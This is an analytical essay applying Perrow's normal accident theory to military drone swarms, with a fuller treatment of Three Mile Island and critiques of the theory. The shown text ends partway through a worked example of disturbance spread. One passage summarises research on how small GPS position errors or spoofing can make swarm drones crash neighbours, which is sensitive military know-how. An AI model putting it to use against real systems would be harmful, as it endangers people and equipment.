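# Perrow's dilemma of centralized and decentralized control, applied to drone swarms under human command

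## Interactive complexity, tight coupling and drone swarms

Normal accident theory is an account of why certain technologies produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999), he sorted systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. He argued that nobody can control a system well if it has a great deal of both, because tight coupling calls for decisions at the top and complexity calls for decisions on the spot. His cases were reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft. Drone swarms are a newer case. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate through software, without a person steering each one. Armed forces hope to achieve swarm command, in which one person would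 direct the whole group by setting its task, its area, its limits and the orders that stop it.

Suppose an officer sends a hundred drones to search a valley. They fly in loose formation, each keeping its position relative to its neighbours. One drone's satellite-navigation receiver develops a small error, and the drone starts to report a position ten metres from its true one. That drone is unharmed, but a neighbour with working equipment shifts to keep formation and flies into a pylon. The officer's screen shows one loss, and an inspection of the wreck would find no defect. The officer must decide whether to halt the swarm or leave the matter to the rules on board. Only the command post has a view of all hundred drones, but a sudden halt might bunch them together around the same pylon. The designers of the onboard rules, however, did not anticipate this fault. Whether Perrow's argument covers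 this case depends on what he meant by interactive complexity and tight coupling, and on how the drones keep formation.

### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow started from the premise that every part of a system sometimes fails. He counted design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment as parts. Often one part fails and the damage spreads along a path that anyone familiar with the system could trace. Perrow called this a component failure accident. It is by far the most common kind of accident, and people can in principle prevent it.

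A system accident comes from what Perrow called the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", a phrase that a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* identified as central to the book. His model was Three Mile Island, where, according to his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators did what they had been trained to do, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

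Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. He compared them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Perrow was also strict about which accidents counted as "normal". He excluded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a military case that was not normal in Perrow's sense. In February 1991 a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A rounding error in the battery's timekeeping had grown with every hour of running, but the army knew the cause and a fix existed.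 The study also argues that accident theorists overlook how armed forces acquire software, often from contractors and with little input from the soldiers who will use it. A swarm crash caused by a bug somebody had already reported would therefore be evidence of a procurement problem and would do little to test Perrow's theory.

### The two properties

A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. In a linear system, by contrast, parts affect one another in the expected order, or at least visibly. Perrow counted a crane cable breaking above a boiler as a linear event because the operator who sees it knows what comes next, although nobody planned it.

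His example of the opposite is a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and ignited. The cargo and the engines were connected by proximity, not by design, and the crew could not have known of the connection until there was a fire.

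Proximity heads the list of signs by which Perrow recognised complexity:

| Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
|---|---|
| Parts lie close together | Parts stand apart |
| Common-mode connections (several parts depend on one shared thing) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
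| Multiple controls that interact | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| Indirect information about what is happening | Direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

Common-mode connections bring a danger of their own, the common-mode failure, in which many supposedly independent parts fail at once from one shared cause.

Tight coupling means that parts have no slack between them, so a change in one quickly changes others and leaves little time to recover. It concerns how fast and how far problems spread, whether or not anyone understands them.

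| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps follow one fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods exist |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or people | Slack is available |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | People can find buffers and backups on the spot |
| Substitutes are few, and designers must provide them beforehand | Substitutes turn up by luck |

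Interactive complexity and tight coupling vary independently, as Perrow's everyday examples show. A university is complex. Students, teachers, departments and budgets affect one another in ways nobody plans, and the institution even values this. But it is loosely coupled, because another teacher can cover for an absent one, a dean can delay or retract a bad decision, and students can take courses in many orders. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. An engineer can understand exactly why it is failing and still be unable to stop the failure from spreading to the rest of the structure. An assembly line is linear, since a breakdown in the middle will not interact in a surprising way with one near the end, and it is also fairly loosely coupled. A chemical plant is both complex and tightly coupled, particularly where engineers use waste heat from one stage to warm another.

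Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow remarked that the production of F-16 fighters is anything but simple, yet linear. The difference between complex and linear systems is also a matter of degree. Most interactions in even the most complex system are planned and visible, and a linear system has at least one source of surprises, its environment.

### Perrow's chart

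Perrow used the two properties to sort systems into a chart with four cells. Dams and rail transport are tightly coupled and linear. Assembly lines, trade schools and the post office are loosely coupled and linear. Universities and research firms are loosely coupled and complex. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are tightly coupled and complex, the combination in which he expected system accidents.

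Three entries are military. Nuclear weapons accidents and early warning are both in the tight and complex cell. Early warning is the network of satellites, radars and computers that watches for a missile attack, and an episode from June 1980 shows why it belongs there. Command posts received a warning of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers established in under three minutes that the alarm was false, because neither satellites nor radars had detected a launch. Three days later, another false alarm followed. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the device that routed messages to the command posts. The device constantly sent a test message to prove that the line was open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the failing chip turned the zero into a 2. Headquarters had no monitor that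 showed what it was sending.

Perrow puts "military adventures", his label for armed operations in the field, in the loosely coupled and complex cell with universities. An expedition is full of surprises, but commanders can usually wait, regroup, try another road or borrow another unit's trucks. A drone swarm resembles a military adventure because it takes part in an operation in the field, and it resembles early warning because its sensors and computers react to one another faster than a person can follow. Since early warning and military adventures differ mainly in coupling, which one a swarm resembles more depends largely on how much slack it has.

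A system's position on the chart can also change. Perrow thought that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were feasible, and that people find ways to reduce interactive complexity or tight coupling in most systems that have both.

### How a swarm algorithm works

A swarm algorithm is the set of rules by which each drone chooses its next action from its own sensors and its neighbours' messages. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes the usual loop. Each drone estimates its position and velocity from its sensors and exchanges these estimates with the other drones. It then calculates how far away the others are and how fast they are moving relative to itself, and uses these results and its goals to work out its own steering command. No central computer directs the drones'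 movements.

The best-known rules for the steering step come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without scripting the path of every bird, so he gave each simulated bird, or "boid", a few rules about its near neighbours. An online textbook from Ohio State University lists them:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
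- Alignment: steer towards the neighbours' average heading.
- Cohesion: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

A simple way to combine them is a weighted sum:

new velocity = present velocity + *a* × separation + *b* × alignment + *c* × cohesion

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how strongly each rule counts. The formula has no term for the flock as a whole, yet when every boid applies it, the group turns and re-forms much as starlings do. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, recommends rules of this kind for military swarms. Enloe points out that no drone needs to know about all the others, so the group survives the loss of members and can keep working when jamming cuts it off from its base.

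The same formula explains the crash in the valley. Suppose a drone has one neighbour ten metres to its left and another ten metres to its right. The average of their positions is the drone's own position, so cohesion adds nothing. If the right-hand neighbour wrongly reports that it is twenty metres away, the average moves five metres to the right, and with *c* at 0.1 per second the drone gains half a metre per second of speed in that direction. Separation adds to the drift, because the left-hand neighbour now seems nearer. If there is a pylon on the right, the outcome depends on whether the rule for avoiding obstacles outweighs the others.

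Yao and colleagues showed in simulation that a false position reading for one drone can make another crash. They studied GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals, but a faulty receiver that produced the same wrong position would have the same effect on the neighbours. In their example, five drones fly to a destination and one must pass an obstacle. The attacker shifts the apparent position of another drone by five or ten metres. For the drone passing the obstacle, the pull towards formation then exceeds the push away from the obstacle, and it crashes even though its own GPS signal was not attacked. Many defences against spoofing ignore errors of up to ten metres, because ordinary GPS is no more accurate than that and a drone flying alone can tolerate them.

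The researchers then wrote two programs that search for such weaknesses automatically. One succeeded in 48.8% of cases on a widely used swarm algorithm and found nothing on another. The other, an improved version, succeeded on both, averaging 60.2% and 86.5%, and did so more often in larger swarms. These figures measure how often a deliberate search finds a damaging error, so they don't estimate how often swarms crash. They do show that a small error in one drone and an unlucky balance of weights in the design, each harmless by itself, can combine to destroy something else.

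### What a swarm is not

People apply the word "swarm" to almost any large number of drones. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bomber bases with drones that its agents had smuggled close to the targets in wooden containers. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), reports that the operation used 117 drones and took eighteen months to prepare. The drones struck together across several time zones, but according to Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), each reportedly had its own pilot. The coordination came from the plan and the people, and a fault in one drone could not spread to another through software. Veselov similarly argues that even when Russia launches hundreds of Shahed attack drones at Ukrainian cities, the raid is a salvo rather than a swarm, because the drones generally follow assigned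 routes.

A drone light show is the opposite case, with plenty of software and no local choice. Enloe explains that one central system sends each drone its exact position, and that the drones only appear to respond to each other. Such a show can still fail all at once. Yao and colleagues mention one in Hong Kong where GPS jamming brought down 46 drones, a common-mode failure because every drone relied on the same signal.

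Autonomy in a single weapon does not make a swarm. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a report that a Ukrainian manufacturer once sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. A drone that finds its own way to a target may be alarming for other reasons, but it raises questions about swarms only if it adjusts to its neighbours.

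### How far drones act as swarms in 2026

Whether a group of drones counts as a swarm depends on how strict the definition is. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, reserved the word for groups that maintain a shared picture of the situation and jointly reassign tasks with no leader or central controller, and they had seen no evidence that any existed. (Both run companies that sell software or services for such distributed systems.) Veselov's definition requires only autonomous systems on a common mission with limited human control. The looser definition is enough for Perrow's question, because failures can interact through the software that drones use to respond to one another.

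By that looser standard, Ukraine has small swarms in combat. The main developer is Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company whose software has been in use at the front since April 2024, on more than 100,000 missions according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The Decoder, summarising the Wall Street Journal, describes a typical mission with three drones. An operator marks the area, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position, and two drones with explosives follow. The software determines which one attacks and when. Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that humans still choose the targets (*Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, Kyiv Post, 2026).

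Other systems in use fall between a swarm and a scripted formation. In *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a system for cargo drones in which an operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones fly themselves without GPS until the operator takes manual control for the last few minutes. Deliveries by one battalion doubled within a month. The ministry does not mention the drones adjusting to one another in flight. If they don't, the system is closer to the light show than to a swarm.

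Russia has much greater mass and less coordination. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, judges in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries no equipment for operator control and seems to coordinate in groups using visual markings. That would be a crude swarm compared with the system the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has advertised since 2021, in which a large drone commands up to ten small ones and reassigns their tasks in flight, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone has fielded Kronshtadt's system. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Changed Warfare Forever With AI-Guided Attack Drone Swarms*, the United States, China, France and South Korea are also developing swarms, but only Ukraine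 was confirmed to be using them regularly at the time of the report.

Drone swarms everywhere are limited in scale. Veselov says Ukrainians coordinate three, eight or at most twenty-five drones, far fewer than the hundred in the valley. Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, told AFP that the existing projects are small but growing and that mass deployment is possible in the coming years.

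## Perrow's argument that some systems cannot be controlled well

The officer's choice over the valley, whether to step in or trust the drones' onboard rules, is much like the question Perrow found in reactors and chemical plants of who should decide when something goes wrong. Under centralized control the people at the top decide, while under decentralized control the people nearest the trouble decide and may have to improvise.

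### The argument and its premises

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, in a survey of accident theories, lays Perrow's argument out in steps. With the conclusion on its own line, it runs:

1. A system with high interactive complexity needs decentralized control.
2. A tightly coupled system needs centralized control.
3. An organization cannot be centralized and decentralized at the same time.
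4. Therefore no organization can control well a system that is both highly complex and tightly coupled.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a particular system can be controlled well has to show that it lacks one of the two properties or that one of the premises is false.

SINTEF explains that complex systems generate many tasks that managers cannot standardize in advance, so junior staff need discretion and need to talk directly to one another. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow also favors decentralizing such systems because only operators at the lower levels can understand how several failures, some quite small, are interacting. For example, a worker beside a pump may hear that it sounds wrong, but that detail is easily lost by the time a report reaches head office.

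Tight coupling calls for central control because events move fast in a fixed order, and only the top has a complete view. SINTEF adds that two activities can collide before the people running them know about each other. It gives the example of a railway, where trains on a single track cannot steer around each other. Before a collision at Åsta, in Norway, a train left a station by forcing open a switch, and the traffic controllers had no effective way of reaching the crew. SINTEF doubts that Åsta was a system accident, since one error was enough to cause it, but the case does show the danger in a tightly coupled system when central controllers cannot reach the people operating its parts.

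Control can be central even when no superior gives orders on the spot. SINTEF counts programmed and drilled emergency responses as centralization because people at the top made those decisions earlier.

Perrow is most cautious about the premise that an organization cannot be both centralized and decentralized. He calls the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible", but SINTEF's summary omits the "perhaps". If the combination is impossible, no design for a complex and tightly coupled system will be adequate, but if it is only difficult, some organizations might manage it, with drawbacks.

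SINTEF remarks that Perrow's premise, that an organization cannot be both centralized and decentralized, sounds like a tautology, but an organization could centralize its purchasing and decentralize its repairs. The premise has force only when it concerns the same decision in the same emergency, where an operator must carry out a drill without argument and also judge whether the drill fits. SINTEF notes that enough centralization for some technologies may require harsh discipline and very little autonomy. People who work under such conditions get little practice in improvising, which makes it harder for them to do both. Researchers who study high reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, reject the premise and argue that a shared culture can keep order while leaving people free to act.

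The premises assign a form of control to each cell of Perrow's chart:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Centralize | Centralize for the coupling and decentralize for the complexity |
| **Loose coupling** | Either will work | Decentralize |

Only the top right cell contains a dilemma, but a system can move into it suddenly. On 28 November 2004, gas from a damaged well began boiling up through the sea around Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. The planners had not thought the work on that well especially complex. The crew needed drilling mud to regain control, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but it was off because it too might have ignited the gas. SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling change more during an accident than Perrow implied. An organization that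 had sensibly centralized control for a linear system could then have the wrong form of control when an accident happens.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a closed loop. That water heated a second loop, where water boiled into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure in the first loop high enough to prevent boiling. At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped.

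| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The safety system shuts down the turbine |
| 4 seconds | A relief valve opens automatically to let off rising pressure |
| 8 seconds | Control rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close, but sticks open |
| 14 seconds | An operator sees that the emergency pumps are running, but not that closed valves block their lines |
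| About 8 minutes | The operators find the closed valves and open them |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |

Both delays had ordinary causes. Somebody had left the emergency lines closed after a routine test. Physics Today reported that a maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights and that no one knows why the operators missed the other. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the operators needed about eight minutes to detect the problem and restore the flow. The stuck relief valve was harder to find. Perrow explains in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that after an earlier failure the company had installed a cheap indicator for this valve, which showed whether a signal had gone to the valve but not whether the valve had moved. The indicator showed the valve closed while the reactor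 lost its cooling water.

The emergency cooling system had come on as designed. But water was turning to steam in the core, and the level in the pressurizer rose even as the plant lost water. No instrument in the control room measured the water level in the core directly. Operators had learned to fear a pressurizer full of water, which can damage the plant and takes a long time to correct, so they cut the emergency cooling back. Over a third of the system's water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

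The first 13 seconds illustrate Perrow's case for centralized control. Nobody in the control room could have chosen among those actions in time. The designers had chosen beforehand, and their choices worked until the valve stuck. The next two hours seem to illustrate the case for decentralized control. The designers had not provided for this combination of faults, and the operators' training about the pressurizer made the situation worse. To do better, the operators would have had to distrust a rule and an instrument within minutes, while about a hundred alarms went off.

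However, the operators at Three Mile Island were the people nearest the trouble, and they did not understand it. This counts against the premise that people on the spot can make sense of a complex failure. Perrow wrote in 1981 that normal accidents are incomprehensible while they are happening, and that operators therefore settle on an explanation they already know. One supervisor recalled that each decision rested on "something we knew about". In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. So Three Mile Island supports only a weaker premise, that people on the spot have a better chance than anyone else of understanding the failure if they are free to question what they have been taught.

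After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, sent out new instructions that favoured keeping the emergency cooling on. Perrow reports that these proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them several months later, and that a revision made them close to the old ones again. The right action depends on the kind of leak, and operators must act before they can know which kind it is. This is probably Perrow's best evidence that no rule set in advance can handle every case in a complex system.

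Perrow also found that risky systems fairly consistently leaned too far towards centralization, which he attributed to designers and managers preferring to keep power at the top. He granted that immediate, centralized responses to failures had advantages, but he complained that organizations neglected what people lower down could contribute.

### Perrow's remedies

Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, and he accepted that it would make systems less efficient. His remedies mostly change the system, so that the organization no longer faces contradictory demands:

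- **Make the system more linear.** Engineers can remove unexpected connections between parts. Perrow's example is the jet engine, which is less complex than the piston engine.
- **Loosen the coupling.** Engineers can add slack or move parts away from one another. Perrow saw no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, where one power failure could endanger both.
- **Scale back or abandon the system.** Perrow reserved this for systems that could kill hundreds of people at one blow or contaminate large areas. Looking back on the book in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he wrote only that such a system "perhaps" should not exist.

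Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, also proposed splitting a complex, tightly coupled system into units joined by monitored links. A fault would then have fewer ways to spread, and people could watch the rest.

Babcock & Wilcox made a change of this sort after Three Mile Island. The relief valve had let a reactor keep running when its turbine stopped, which saved the owners expensive idle time. After talks with the regulator, the company had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did. Plants lost some production but depended less on a valve that was known to stick. Perrow makes a similar comparison between American reactors and Canada's CANDU design, which is reportedly safer and more forgiving but far less efficient. Electricity companies scaled up the American design from smaller, safer naval reactors to save money.

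Loose coupling can also hide danger. In September 1977 the same kind of valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at only about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo passed from office to office, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after the engineer wrote it. Perrow blamed this partly on the loose links between the nuclear industry's companies, plants and regulators, which let the warning get lost. He did not think tighter links would necessarily have helped, since plants were already filing about 2,000 reports a year and operators would have been overwhelmed by the signals.

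For a swarm, these remedies would change the software, the spacing of the drones or the task, but not who gives the orders. Perrow might have wanted some swarms abandoned, depending on what they carried and where they flew.

### Is the theory too vague and too narrow?

Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) observes that safety researchers have largely moved on to other theories, but it defends the idea of a normal accident as useful. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, an especially severe critic, argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined and that it offers little to policymakers. SINTEF also cites his finding that most recent major accidents did not arise from a mismatch between a system's properties and the way its owners organized it.

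Perrow would have agreed that system accidents are rare. Rarity is a weak objection where one accident could poison a region, but it does mean that most accidents would still happen even with the right balance of control. SINTEF replies that the theory also has consequences for less extreme systems. The premise about tight coupling implies, for instance, that a railway needs detailed operating rules and not just general goals. An interview study of Norwegian railway staff gave this some support.

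The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Perrow admitted in a footnote to *Normal Accidents* that he may have judged how complex and coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, using the chart to explain accidents is partly circular. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), quote the footnote and argue that the chart fails to predict which systems are dangerous. It places nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous cell, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining ranks low on the chart but has always been dangerous.

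The comparison of accident rates is only partly relevant to Perrow's chart, which concerns the kind of accident a system is prone to. He thought that mining accidents were mostly preventable component failures, however many miners they killed. But this defence has a second problem. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record, however long, can rule out a future normal accident. Whether a past accident counts as normal can also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

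Measuring complexity and coupling would help, and Perrow thought a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker had done this effectively and supported his theory. Leveson and colleagues want to go further and classify particular designs instead of whole industries, since engineers can usually choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a system. They think Perrow generalized from American nuclear power, where one basic design prevailed. Perrow's own remarks about the CANDU reactor support their view. By the same reasoning, "drone swarms" is too broad a category to place on his chart, and each swarm has to be assessed by its own rules and spacing.

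Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, attacked the theory's central example, arguing that management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain the accident. He also noted that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that explaining the accident by management failures does this equally well.

Much of Perrow's evidence supports Hopkins's argument. The memo about Davis-Besse had predicted the operators' mistake, and valves of the same kind had stuck at least eleven times at other plants. Perrow excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl from his theory because he considered them avoidable, yet he also wrote that Three Mile Island's owners did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. His defence was that warnings stand out only once investigators know which of thousands of reports to look for. This defence is fair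 to the engineers who filed the memo under low priority, but less so to a company that kept relying on a valve with such a record. Hopkins seems to be right that better management could have prevented this accident. The problem with the revised instructions remains, though, because management did pass that lesson on and it was wrong for the next plant.

### Is the theory too pessimistic?

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and tight coupling make systems dangerous, but deny that this makes accidents inevitable. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering method for making such systems safer, adding backups (redundancy). They agree with him that backups add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan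 broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Other methods add no complexity, and some reduce it. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Some protections, such as lifeboats, also work even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident. This weakens Perrow's case for pessimism, which relied heavily on the impossibility of predicting how failures will combine. Designers who cannot list every way a swarm might go wrong may still be able to limit the harm.

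Dulac and colleagues concede that Perrow's own advice to reduce complexity and coupling offers a clue to safer design. The charge about redundancy is therefore somewhat overstated, and the remaining disagreement is about how often his advice is practical. They hold that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Perrow doubted that owners would accept the loss of efficiency. They do not seem to dispute his conclusion that a system that stays both complex and tightly coupled cannot be controlled well, or at least they offer no way of organizing around the problem in the passages where they criticize him. They propose building a different system or deciding openly how much risk is acceptable.

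Perrow defined system accidents by the interaction of failures, but accidents can also happen when nothing has failed, which makes his dilemma harder to escape. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, the deployment of its legs produced brief false signals, which engineers knew to be normal. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed although the legs and the software had both worked as specified. A system made largely of software can presumably have such accidents even if every part passes its tests.

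Leveson and colleagues also question whether people near the trouble can safely decide alone. A pilot who sees danger on the runway is right to abandon the landing and climb away. At busy airports, however, pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, because they had good local information but no view of the whole situation. If local decisions in tightly coupled systems generally need that wider view, decentralized control alone cannot deal with the complexity of those systems, which makes the conflict Perrow described harder to resolve.

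Perrow became somewhat less pessimistic. Many people had feared that old programs, which stored years as two digits, would cause a chain of computer failures at the start of the year 2000. Widespread repairs averted most of the trouble, and the failures that did occur stayed isolated. In *Accidents, Normal* he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a reactor or an aircraft. Others are more like webs, with overlapping links that dissolve and re-form and offer many routes to the same goal. A swarm that re-forms after losing a drone looks like such a web, but the resilience Perrow had in mind came from people, operators and even customers, who found routes that no engineer had planned.

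## Whether a swarm under human command is complex and tightly coupled

Perrow's dilemma applies to a swarm only if the swarm is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Coupling is harder to judge than complexity, because drones avoid one another within fractions of a second but may attack in waves that are hours apart. A fault can spread far more easily during collision avoidance than between waves.

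### Complexity

A swarm in formation has several of Perrow's signs of complexity by design. The drones fly close together, run the same software and keep adjusting to one another's adjustments. Engineers want this feedback, so the question is whether it also produces results that nobody planned.

Researchers call group behaviour "emergent" when no single drone's rules state it. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, contrast a clock with a flock of starlings. Anyone who understands a clock's parts can see how they move the hands. The birds plainly produce the shape of the flock, but how they do so is unclear, and often the only way to learn what such a group will do is to run or simulate it. Vega and Nowzari also argue that emergence depends on what the observer already knows. An engineer who has simulated a swarm a thousand times may not be surprised by its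 emergent behaviour, so emergence alone does not make a swarm complex in Perrow's sense. It does mean that designers cannot predict the swarm's behaviour well enough from its rules and have to test it.

Tests can also mislead because a small change in a setting can abruptly change how a swarm moves. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten drones outdoors near Bordeaux. Each drone responded to only two neighbours, and two settings controlled how strongly it aligned with them and moved towards them. The researchers kept the attraction fixed and raised the alignment in steps from 0.025 to 0.4. At low alignment the drones milled about in a loose cluster, and at high alignment they flew together in one direction. The transition between the two states was sharp, and the group was most sensitive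 to small disturbances near it.

This sensitive range was 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation but 0.1 to 0.2 outdoors. An engineer who trusted the simulation and chose 0.15 would have expected a steady formation and got a jumpy one. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to their simplified model of how a drone moves. Also in simulation, twenty drones needed much stronger alignment than ten to fly in equally good order, so a setting that works for a swarm may stop working when more drones join.

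Experience that might correct such errors is scarce. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent papers that proposed new ways to control or check swarms. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% tested more than three drones outdoors. Yao and colleagues found that the drone that collides may not be the faulty one, so crashes can also be misleading.

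An enemy adds another source of surprise. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied normal accident theory to weapons that select their own targets. He points out that everyone running a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, while a weapon has an opponent who looks for ways to make it fail. The opponent can send false data, exploit predictable behaviour, or field a system that reacts to the swarm in a way neither side has seen. Peacetime trials cover these surprises poorly. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defences need very different software settings for field tests and for real use.

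A large swarm flying close together against a capable enemy is almost certainly complex in Perrow's sense. Size matters a great deal. Three drones have at most three pairs that can affect each other directly, and engineers could plausibly test most of what such a group might do. A hundred drones in a ten-by-ten grid have 180 such pairs, even if each drone responds only to those directly beside, ahead of or behind it.

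### Coupling, layer by layer

The layers of a swarm's activity differ in how much time a fault leaves for recovery:

| Layer | Time in which trouble spreads | Available slack |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Fractions of a second | Enough for software, too little for a person |
| Sharing out tasks | Seconds | Spare drones can take over |
| Weapon release | Seconds to minutes | Some before release, usually none after |
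| Successive waves | Minutes to hours | The commander can hold back the next wave |

In the collision-avoidance system built by Phillips and colleagues, each drone calculates every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts the result as a box in space. If its box overlaps a neighbour's, it takes avoiding action. One check took about half a second, mostly for the broadcast, which leaves software perhaps only three and a half seconds to act. The small radios that the drones could carry made a centralized version too unreliable. The system avoided every collision in outdoor flights of eight drones, but a drone with too little computing time calculates too large a box and may detect a danger that does not exist. In a dense swarm, neighbouring drones would then have to respond to its unnecessary dodge.

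Task allocation tolerates delays and failures better. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, simulated drones that each claim a place in a pattern and keep renewing the claim by radio. Unrenewed claims fade like an ant's scent trail, so a crashed drone's place becomes free without any message about the crash. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement. The swarm's software would drop a silent drone from the roster and give a damaged one an easier job, such as relaying radio messages from high altitude. Perrow would call this slack, because the work can wait a few seconds and another drone can do it.

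Weapon release can be loosely or tightly coupled, depending on how the designers arrange the steps before it. Scharre describes a case in which one step was missing. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery detected what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile but was a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this made it fire, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. A separate firing decision would have given the crew at least a few seconds to doubt the track.

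After release there is often no slack. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a weapon that circles for more than two and a half hours looking for radars to destroy. Its operators can decide not to launch another one, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air. Successive waves are thus loosely coupled only at launch. The commander cannot stop a wave that cannot turn back, even if its targets are an hour away.

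### A disturbance among a hundred drones

Suppose the hundred drones in the grid pass messages to adjacent drones ten times a second. A disturbance that starts in one corner reaches the opposite corner in 18 steps, nine along each side, which takes 1.8 seconds. It has reached 21 drones, including the first, after half a second and 55 after 0.9 seconds.

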